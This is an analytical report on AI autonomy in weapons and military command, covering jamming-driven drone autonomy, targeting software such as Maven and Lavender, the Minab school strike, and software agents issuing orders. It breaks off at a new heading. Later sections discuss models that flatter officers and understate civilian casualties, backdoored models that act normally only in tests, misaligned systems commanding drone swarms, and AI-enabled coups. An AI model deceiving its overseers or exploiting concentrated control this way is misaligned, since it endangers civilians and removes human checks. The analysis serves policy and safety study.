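Outsiders often can't establish whether a person or the weapon itself selected a target, because the damage looks the same either way. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the strikes.

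Many drones can now finish an attack after losing their radio link. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then correct their course without a signal, use onboard cameras to identify and rank targets, choose which one in the group to hit, and detonate on impact.

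*Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones* are larger and designed to return from missions. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a jet built by Boeing, shot down a target drone in a test with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft. The MQ-28 flew itself into position but fired only after the radar aircraft's crew authorised the shot.

Russia's V2U drone is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon in current use. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous when Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine has examined wreckage, but as Russia's enemy it also has reasons to publicise the threat.

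| Weapon | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Steers to the target, and sometimes locks on after launch | Load it, bring it within range, choose the target, fire |
| Switchblade 600, early versions | Follows the chosen target in the final dive | Launch it, fly it, choose the target |
| Spiderweb quadcopters | Correct course without a signal, rank targets, detonate | Prepare and place the drones, choose the group of targets |
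| MQ-28, in the 2025 test | Flies the aircraft into position | Fuel and load it, plan the mission, authorise the shot |
| Harpy | Searches, selects a radar, attacks | Choose the area and time, launch it |
| V2U, as reported | Navigates, searches, selects, attacks | Prepare it, decide where to send it, launch it |

### Why jamming moves decisions onto the drone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video from a camera in the nose. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio, and a jammer disrupts them by transmitting noise. As the drone approaches its target, the pilot's signal gets weaker and the noise from any jammer protecting the target gets stronger. Hills or buildings may also block the signal as the drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds of the flight, when the pilot needs it most.

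How much the software must do depends on when the link fails. If the pilot has already marked a vehicle, the drone only has to keep steering towards it. If the link fails earlier, the drone may have to find that vehicle again among others. If it fails before the pilot has seen anything worth attacking, the drone must select a target itself or give up. As jammers reach further out, the link fails earlier, and control passes to the drone first at the "guide" control point, then at "identify", and finally at "decide".

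Jamming also prevents the operator of a supervised weapon from stopping it for the rest of its flight. The American directive requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to break off or ask its operator, and a jammed drone can only break off. An army that loses half its drones this way will be under heavy pressure to let them continue their attacks without an operator.

Drones can resist jamming without being fully autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Jamming doesn't affect the fibre, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

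### How much autonomy Ukraine's drones have

Trench Art, a publication on military affairs, reports that short-range FPV drones were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025, and that fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front followed in 2026. In its view, AI that steers the last part of the flight has "largely solved" the jamming problem. By contrast, *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the American think tank CSIS, calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course when they lose it.

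Both can be right. Software that keeps tracking a target over the last few hundred metres helps against a jammer beside that target, but not if the drone loses contact on the way there and has no other way to navigate.

The best-known performance figure comes from Kateryna Bondar, a Ukrainian-American scholar and former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes her finding that AI-guided drones often need "just one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine". If those numbers are averages, each drone's chance of success rises from about 12% to at least 50%, and the same stock of drones would destroy four to nine times as many targets.

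That is a large improvement, though "often" allows for many worse results, and Bondar's figure is not a measured hit rate for the whole front. She also co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, so the two publications are not independent sources. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many drones carried such software in 2026. CSIS describes target recognition and help with navigation as "already routine" in Ukraine, but that could mean a tenth or most of the hundreds of thousands of drones its armed forces use each month.

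In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), which tracks the conflict, found that drones with machine learning could home in on a target, lock on to it and navigate without GPS. People still had to identify the target, and to modify or retrain the software when the drones moved somewhere unfamiliar. Retraining is manual work that older weapons did not need. It also gives the people who choose the training images some influence over what the drone will later classify as a tank.

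It is less clear how far Russia has gone. According to CSIS, no country has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, and Russia's V2U comes closest. But later in the same paper, CSIS warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The first statement is more careful, and the second is part of an argument for faster American experiments. Russia probably has a drone that sometimes selects its own targets, but there is no public information on how often it selects the right ones.

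If the AI only steers the final approach, a person still chooses every target. But the same number of pilots can attack many more targets, so each decision may get less attention than it did when most drones missed.

### The models on drones and the models in data centres

The software that steers these drones is narrow AI that runs on a small onboard computer and compares camera images with patterns it has learned. It does not make plans or use information about the wider war. If it fails, the drone hits the wrong vehicle or loses track of its target.

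The largest general-purpose models run in data centres, which a jammed drone can't reach. Jamming makes onboard autonomy attractive, but it also makes it hard for the most capable models to control a drone in its last seconds of flight. This obstacle is shrinking as smaller general-purpose models that fit on a vehicle get better.

In most published military uses, general-purpose models advise people. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Scale AI, an American company that works for the Pentagon, promotes going further with what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. Just Security says it is unclear where this would fall under the Pentagon's definitions, which were written for individual weapons. CSIS wants the Pentagon to count any software that selects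 targets and directs force as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs only on a server.

At least one company has connected such models to explosives. Wired reported in February 2026 that the start-up Scout AI had put its system in charge of a self-driving vehicle and two armed drones at a military base in California. A person typed an order to destroy a truck. A large model broke the order into tasks for smaller models on the vehicles, and the drones found the truck and blew it up. The company ran this demonstration with a target chosen in advance, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform in combat. But it shows that a general-purpose model can control most of the steps between an order and an explosion once someone has built the connections and loaded the explosives.

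### What AI companies allow

Companies that supply general-purpose models can set conditions on their use, and the Pentagon has been trying to remove those conditions. According to Liang, it adopted a policy in early 2026 requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

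Anthropic's disputed limit on weapons applied only to those that attack without human involvement. The armed forces could still use Claude to help choose targets, which this report counts as advice rather than direct control.

Its competitors have accepted weaker limits. Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 and published part of it. The agreement bars using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, so this clause may not rule out any weapon.

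The White House memorandum of June 2026 goes beyond contract terms by telling agencies to make sure that no company is able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, block its use, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though exceptions can last up to a year.

A government has good reason not to want a company to be able to disable its weapons in the middle of a battle. Pakistan refused American nuclear locks for much the same reason. But a company without that power needs the government's consent to stop a misuse or to withdraw a model that has begun to behave dangerously. Once a model runs on a drone that is out of radio contact, neither the company nor the government can withdraw it.

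### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) describes it as a four-star command with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy. Xinhua also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the command is supposed to overhaul how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones, and that the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will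 also create its own component.

The command barely exists yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page plan dated 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team setting up the command must consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, and the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to operate at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the plan, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

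Despite its name, the command's approved mission is mostly about quantity and cost. Vincent quotes a description of it as building and sustaining affordable "unmanned capabilities". A drone that a pilot steers by hand is unmanned but not autonomous, and the published plan does not change who may approve an attack. One of the first deadlines, 4 December, was for telling the services to set up careers in robotics, so the planners evidently expect to need people.

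The command could still affect how much the Pentagon delegates to machines. Under the 2023 directive, officials outside the operational commands must approve most autonomous weapons, and commanders may use them only as approved. A headquarters that both buys and uses drones would have a strong interest in quick approvals. It may affect delegation more by influencing the revised directive than through its own orders.

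Armed forces also have reasons apart from jamming to want fewer people near the fighting. One is that a drone has no crew to rescue if it is shot down. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS.

### Loading, arming and launching

Militaries have moved people away from the front faster than they have automated their work. CSIS estimates that a single FPV drone strike takes a crew of three to six. A pilot flies each drone, another operator monitors the sensors and jamming warnings, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. Others have to bring the drones forward, charge the batteries and make repairs.

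Software could take over some of these jobs much sooner than others. Terminal guidance already does part of the pilot's work, and narrow AI does well at tasks like recognising objects on a screen. An army could delegate the commander's decision to software at any time by changing an order. The engineer's job is harder to automate because somebody has to fit a charge to a drone by hand in a cellar or a wood, often with parts that vary between batches. Robots that could do this reliably are not in general military use.

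In the weapons described here, armed forces have delegated guidance more completely than any other control point. They have also delegated most of detection and part of identification. Far fewer weapons select their own targets. Harpy, air defence systems in automatic mode and probably the V2U do so, mostly against targets that are easy to recognise or in places where their owners accept mistakes. People still authorise the use of all these weapons, but a commander who launches a Harpy authorises it to search an area and may not learn which radar it found until afterwards. People can call off a weapon only while they can communicate with it.

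Arming and launching still depend on physical work, which is a safeguard if a program gains control of a drone's software. The program could not load the drone, and because an FPV drone destroys itself when it attacks, a crew would have to prepare another one for each further attack. The crew could refuse, or notice that the orders made no sense. But people who load weapons seldom know the intended target, so they may have no more basis for objecting than a missile silo crew.

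The need for people to load and position weapons also protects only against attacks they have not yet prepared. For Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainians loaded drones, hid them in lorries and sent the lorries across Russia. The drones then took off by remote command. A navy that keeps missiles in their launch tubes has likewise done most of the manual work in advance. The need for manual work therefore limits an AI less when more loaded weapons are standing ready, and a force that buys drones by the hundred thousand will be tempted to keep more of them loaded and ready.

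## Command software and the step from advice to order

Officers base their orders to use drones and missiles on advice from their staff, and in several armed forces software now prepares much of that advice. It ranks possible targets, matches them with weapons and estimates how many civilians an attack would endanger. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the software has escaped scrutiny because officials assume that it leaves human judgement intact.

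### Telling advice from control

Software that advises a commander has in effect taken over the decision if he can do nothing with the advice except accept it. Three questions help to show whether that has happened:

1. Does the person have relevant information that the software did not supply?
2. Does the person have time to use it?
3. Does the person ever decide otherwise?

The first two cover the information and time that effective control requires. The third concerns evidence of that control, such as refusals, which outsiders can sometimes count even though they can rarely see how carefully someone thinks.

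The number of recommendations that reviewers reject means little without the software's error rate. Suppose a share *e* of its recommendations is wrong and reviewers reject a share *r* of all recommendations. They catch *r*/*e* of the errors if every rejection is correct, and less if some rejections are mistaken.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Recommendations that reviewers reject | Largest share of errors they can be catching |
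|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% |

Reviewers who reject 1% of recommendations may be catching nearly every error or barely checking, depending on how often the software is wrong. An armed force that doesn't know its software's error rate can mix in recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers approve.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) shares Hawley's worry that people watch a reliable system less closely. He also distinguishes puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, such as what an enemy intends. Whether a building is a barracks is a puzzle, because a reviewer can in principle find out. A forecast of enemy intentions may remain debatable even after the war, so the software that produced it has no clear error rate to compare with how often people refuse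 its advice.

### From sensor data to strike order in Maven

The best-documented American command software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which was meant to relieve analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. The fullest official account of what the system does now is *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer addressed to a House subcommittee in May.

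Maven gathers drone video, intercepted signals, commercial data and other intelligence on one screen, and its models pick out possible targets. KTVZ, an American broadcaster, describes a demonstration in which Stanley showed how the software moves a potential target into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff previously did this in eight or nine separate systems, moving each detection by hand. According to *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a 2026 paper by Küsters and Conradie from the European think tank cep, the proposal then goes up the chain of command for approval.

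Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks. Over 50,000 people use Maven, from troops in the field to the president. But he does not say in his statement who approves a strike, how many approvals it needs or what the approver sees. He says the time needed to coordinate targeting across the Middle East fell "from weeks to hours", which leaves people time to think. He also says "targeting timelines" fell "from days into seconds". He doesn't define that phrase, but if it covers the whole process up to approval, people have no time to think before a strike is approved.

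Maven reportedly also includes Claude. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Anthropic's software to plan thousands of bombings in Iran, even though Pentagon leaders had announced a ban on the company. The senior members of the House Armed Services Committee told NOTUS they lacked a clear picture of how the military was using AI. Its chairman said he wasn't looking for that kind of detail.

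Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine how a command system with general-purpose AI might work. Analysts ask the system for targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to attack it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system displays a warning that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

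People make several real choices in this example and seem to have time to make them. They would still fail the first part of the test, because the location, the identification and the estimate of civilian harm all come from the same system. If that system has mistaken a clinic for a command post, the commander and the lawyer will base their decisions on the wrong facts, however careful they are.

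### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza. By their account, Lavender scored residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point its list held as many as 37,000 names. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

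That check could catch Lavender's mistakes only when it had named a woman, so a man wrongly marked as a fighter would still pass. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's finding that people often served as a "rubber stamp" although the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. On a list of 37,000, a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people.

If the officers' account is accurate, the people approving names failed the first two parts of the test and had little basis for rejecting any name. But the army has denied using AI to identify militants, and described its systems as tools for analysts, who must verify each target independently. The six officers were anonymous, and they spoke mostly about the first weeks of the war, so their evidence can't show what the army did later.

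According to the magazine, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample by hand and found it about 90% accurate. Commanders thus deliberately accepted the lists, errors included. Like someone who switches on an automatic gun, they chose a rule rather than individual targets. Soldiers still planned each attack and dropped the bombs, but Lavender largely controlled the "identify" control point.

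### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Küsters and Conradie cite 175 from Iranian media. Most of the dead were children. Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reports that American forces were attacking the military base next door, which had once included the school building.

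The Pentagon has not published its findings. It opened an investigation in March but delayed the review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the results. Most public information comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg and other outlets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a strongly partisan newsletter, says the Bloomberg report lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

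A Chinese summary of the American coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives more detail. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

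There is strong evidence that the strike rested on an outdated record, but it is less clear what the software did with that record. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but notes that the unpublished inquiry leaves the role of AI unresolved. Küsters and Conradie write that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school, but nobody has established that. One of their two sources is a newsletter post, and the other is a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI Got the Blame for the Iran School Bombing", which hardly supports their claim. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but this is his opinion rather than a finding.

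On the first part of the test, independent information existed but apparently did not reach the people who approved the strike. Some of them seem to have assumed that all was well because the machine gave no warning, a typical error of automation bias. The second part is harder to judge. Keating, citing Bloomberg, puts the school among 1,000 targets struck that day, or one every 86 seconds. But armed forces usually choose the targets for the opening of a campaign well in advance, so somebody may have had weeks to look at a newer photograph. On the third part, the Pentagon has not disclosed how many proposed targets its staff rejected.

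Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This should catch some outdated records, but it also gives staff more reason to assume that the software has checked the intelligence.

### The Chinese ship

That spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel preparing to board the ship, and that military aircraft were already in the air.

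An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which added no evidence but gave the claim the same format as reports that analysts had checked. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

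The commanders who received the report had only its text at first, so they began preparing an operation without independent information. Officials then checked the underlying intelligence, found the error and called the operation off. They had time to do this because a cargo ship moves slowly. In the end, the episode passes all three parts of the test.

Officials caught the error late, however, and perhaps by luck. Keating points out that nobody has explained how they discovered it. According to Schuler, the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no common standard for verifying information that AI produces. If the report had described a truck about to drive into a tunnel, officials might not have found the error until after the strike.

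### Lost control or bad intelligence

In all three cases, people gave the orders. No published account describes software that launched a weapon or sent a boarding party, and even Küsters and Conradie write that Claude did not override an operator.

Some critics think that humans have already lost control. They argue that the United States and Israel both formally meet the requirement for a human in the loop, but that pressure for speed and volume makes real control unlikely. They mostly blame institutions rather than the technology, since researchers had described automation bias and opaque models years before these systems entered service.

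Defenders see this as a familiar kind of failure. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always "bad intel officers" who never questioned where their data came from. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Two summaries of the CNN report show how easily the same event fits either view. Schuler writes that a chatbot misidentified the cargo, whereas The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst.

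The defenders' best argument comes from Minab. An analyst had recorded the correct information in 2019, in a database that the planners did not use. Maven is meant partly to connect databases, and a version that included the analyst's note could have saved the school. Stanley says that AI often sorts large amounts of data more accurately than any analyst working alone. Küsters and Conradie reply that there is no evidence that AI targeting has reduced civilian deaths, and that precision helps little if people have no time to catch the remaining errors.

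Schneider's comparison with bad officers only partly supports the defenders, because she also thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. A careless analyst's reports used to look careless. Of the three cases, the Chinese ship is closest to ordinary bad intelligence, and Lavender is closest to a loss of control, if the officers' account is right. The Minab case began with an old-fashioned error in a file, but using Maven gave people a new reason not to look for it.

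A fair comparison would count both the errors that software causes and those it prevents, but the Pentagon does not seem to keep the necessary records. In February 2024, American aircraft attacked dozens of sites in Iraq and Syria. Newswav, a news site, describes a man named Abdul-Rahman as the first known civilian killed in strikes that the United States acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI. But when asked about civilian deaths in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what legislators should ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

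### How long an approval takes

Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI is taking on more of the work of identifying targets and leaving less time to intervene. Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026) relays more of her article, including the point that it is becoming hard to establish after a strike whether the operator made a meaningful judgement beforehand. It also raises the question of whether the operator has enough authority, as well as time and information. Authority is a useful addition to the test, since a sergeant who notices the football pitch may have no power to stop the missile.

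*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, almost certainly announces this hearing. The five witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so members heard the worry about speed without an official account of how long an approval takes.

Time may be less scarce than the witnesses feared, at least for fixed targets. If each target needed half an hour of review (an invented figure) by a person with separate sources, 13,000 targets would take 6,500 hours. Over the 75 days between the start of the war and Stanley's statement, that would require about 11 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing all 1,000 of the first day's targets that same day would require 63 people, compared with Maven's 50,000 users.

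The estimate leaves out targets that staff proposed but the force never struck, and trained reviewers are hard to find. Even so, an armed force that gives a fixed site only a few seconds of human attention does so mostly by choice. A launcher that will drive away in five minutes is different, because adding reviewers doesn't extend the deadline.

### When software sends the orders

In all these cases a person had to turn the software's output into an order. *Software agents* could remove that step. An agent is a program, usually built on a general-purpose model, that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software. In a command system, it could send *taskings*, or instructions, to units, aircraft or sensors.

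The Pentagon has deployed more than 60,000 AI agents through its internal AI platform, according to Stanley. His examples are office work, such as searching the US Code or answering questions about the law of armed conflict. He also mentions an "Agentic Warfighting" project with the American command in Europe, meant to improve decisions and automate processes. None of this shows that agents send strike orders, and no public source reports that they do.

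A tasking sent by an agent takes effect unless somebody stops it, whereas a recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it. Most taskings would not be attacks. An agent might send a drone to watch one road instead of another, or move a tanker aircraft so that some bombers can refuel and others can't. Because of these earlier taskings, a commander reviewing a proposed strike may have images of only one site and only one aircraft within range. He still makes the final decision, but the agent has already largely determined what information he has and how long he has to decide.

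*Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense essay by the National Defense University researchers Annett and Giordano, argues that the main problem with relying on final approval is that positioning forces and ranking targets come first and can narrow the choice until approval means little. Annett and Giordano also reject requiring a person to approve every intermediate step, because the software would then lose the speed that made it attractive.

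An agent with permission to send strike taskings would issue genuine orders, unlike the forger described earlier, because headquarters would have delegated authority to it. A crew that checked such an order would find nothing wrong. If the crew had no discretion, the agent would directly control their weapon.

In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call it "insubordination by algorithm" when an agent does something nobody anticipated and so exceeds its commander's intent. They conclude that agents should not be the "primary drivers" of military command. In their view, commanders are valuable partly because they can slow things down, whereas two sides with fast agents could react to each other faster than anyone could follow.

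Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish several faults that might loosely be called insubordination, all of which researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models. An enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and badly in use. Training might also reward slightly the wrong thing, so that the system ranks targets that are easy to confirm above those that matter. Or a model may give officers the answers they want and understate civilian casualties. If a model only gives advice, somebody might reject the bad proposal that any of these faults produces, but an agent would issue it as an order. If many headquarters run the same model, the fault may appear in all of them.

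Annett and Giordano want commanders to build their intent into the software beforehand, as limits and priorities that apply to everything it does. They describe this using the mathematics of filters. *A*(*f*) represents the agent's behaviour, sorted by how quickly each part changes. The slow parts include the operation's aim and legal limits, while the fast parts are reactions to local events. The commander sets a weighting function, *W*(*f*), which strengthens or weakens each part to produce the system's actual behaviour, *S*(*f*). The filter preserves the slow parts and restrains the fast ones when circumstances require.

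The idea has a serious weakness, because how fast information changes is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. The mistake at Minab was in a record that had not changed for years. The proposal also does not keep people in charge of particular attacks. A commander who sets the weights and lets the agent act has chosen a rule, much as Lavender's users did, and the agent decides what the rule means for each target. Letting it do so, like using automatic guns, is far riskier in a town than on an empty sea.

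Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose nearly the opposite. They want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, one named person to answer for each engagement, and the software to keep a readable record of its reasoning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the House plan for guidelines on advisory systems covers planning, target development and the choice of weapons as well as the final recommendation, so it would at least put the early stages under written rules.

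The memo's approach looks practical for strikes on fixed targets but not for thousands of small taskings an hour, so armed forces will probably sort taskings by whether they can be reversed. Agents could then issue reversible orders, such as sending a drone to look at a road, while people kept control of irreversible ones, such as launching a missile. The people who approve strikes would still need at least one source of information that the agents do not direct, because otherwise the agents' choices about where to look would gradually determine which strikes are approved.

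## When one system commands many weapons

A software agent that directs one battery can misuse only that battery, but the harm an agent could do grows with the number of weapons it directs and the number of headquarters that run the same model. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how both numbers could rise until a single fault subverts a large part of an armed force. He wrote the article for Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

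### Obedience with a little independence

Torges treats an armed force as a network in which orders become more detailed as they pass down. If a commander orders the capture of an island, officers below turn that into instructions to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare the landing craft and fire at a particular target. The commander controls the force only because the people below interpret and carry out orders faithfully. If they stopped doing so, the force would split into parts working against each other.

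Officers also keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what their unit sees, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. A corrupt or deceived general therefore doesn't automatically gain control of everyone under his command.

According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several commanders refused orders during South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse. But soldiers have often gone along with such orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a few people could use AI to seize a country, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The people who staged them needed other armed people to join in or stand aside.

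Replacing people with obedient machines removes even this unreliable check. Torges sees this starting with front-line units. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" plans, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated or refused. At the next level up, a lead drone could receive an order to suppress the air defences in a sector, then plan every manoeuvre and attack for its swarm. The person who used to direct each drone would then direct only the leader. Armed forces could repeat this step at higher levels until one person commanded a fully automated force.

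A force commanded by one system would be fast and coordinated, but it would also carry out a corrupted order without opposition. The danger rises long before one system commands everything, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. Whether armed forces will hand over that much control is a separate question.

### A thousand drones under five controllers

Suppose an army has 1,000 armed drones and can control them in three ways.

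| Who controls the drones | Drones affected when one controller fails | Drones affected by one flaw in a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crews with one drone each | 1 | None, because no model is in command |
| Five lead systems with 200 drones each, running five unrelated models | 200 | 200 |
| Five lead systems with 200 drones each, all running the same model | 200 | 1,000 |

Now suppose that each crew and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year (an invented figure). The average loss is the same in all three cases, ten drones a year, but the chance of losing more than half the force in one year is very different. With separate crews, it is practically zero. With five unrelated models, it is about 1 in 100,000, because at least three would have to fail in the same year. If all five lead systems run one model, it is 1 in 100.

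Truly unrelated models are hard to find, because developers use similar training data and buy many of the same components. If a tenth of the serious faults came from something that all five models shared, the chance of losing the whole force would be about 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the risk with a single model, but a hundred times the risk with five independent ones.

Five copies of a model may offer no more independent judgment than one, because they have learned exactly the same things. Whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. If two copies of a program replaced a two-person launch crew, for example, each would tend to approve the mistakes it would have made itself. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that commanders who rely on shared models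 lose the variety of thinking that lets somebody notice what the models miss.

Copies don't always fail together, though. Five swarms over different terrain receive different images, so if their model mistakes a snow-covered tractor for a gun, only the swarms that encounter one will make that error. A bad software update or a misleading order sent to every swarm is more dangerous because it can make all the copies fail together.

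*As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI* (2026) reports that Anduril and the US Navy launched 30 AI drone boats in May 2025, and that all of them were left idling in the water after their systems rejected their inputs. Thirty boats with separate crews would be unlikely to all stall on the same day. The failure was harmless, but in a battle the Navy would have lost the use of the whole group.

However, the 1,000 crews are less independent than the table assumes, because they attend the same courses and may work from the same wrong map. The US Army taught all its Patriot crews to trust their software, so a second crew would have been a poor check on the one that shot down the Tornado.

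### One opening for a usurper, an enemy and a faulty system

Torges names three threats that could exploit concentrated control: a foreign enemy, an insider staging a coup, and the AI system itself. The AI system is a threat if it makes a catastrophic mistake or is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

The enemy has neither authority nor access and must break in. The usurper may already have the authority, and needs only a force that won't refuse orders. The misaligned system already has access, because the army has put it in charge of the drones. All three benefit when the drones obey one lead system, because the drones will carry out its orders whatever the reason for them. Anyone or anything that controls the lead system therefore controls 200 drones. With 1,000 separate crews, each of the three would have to persuade, deceive or disable people one group at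 a time.

Making AI reliably do what its users want would therefore address the misaligned system but give the usurper a better tool. Forethought points out that a perfectly aligned AI that loyally served the leader of a coup would still be catastrophic. The concern also doesn't depend on believing that AI will rebel. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that rogue AI will overthrow governments by force, but considers poorly controlled military AI a clear, large-scale threat.

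### Three safeguards from nuclear practice

Nuclear weapons also put enormous force in a few hands, and Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from the way states control them.

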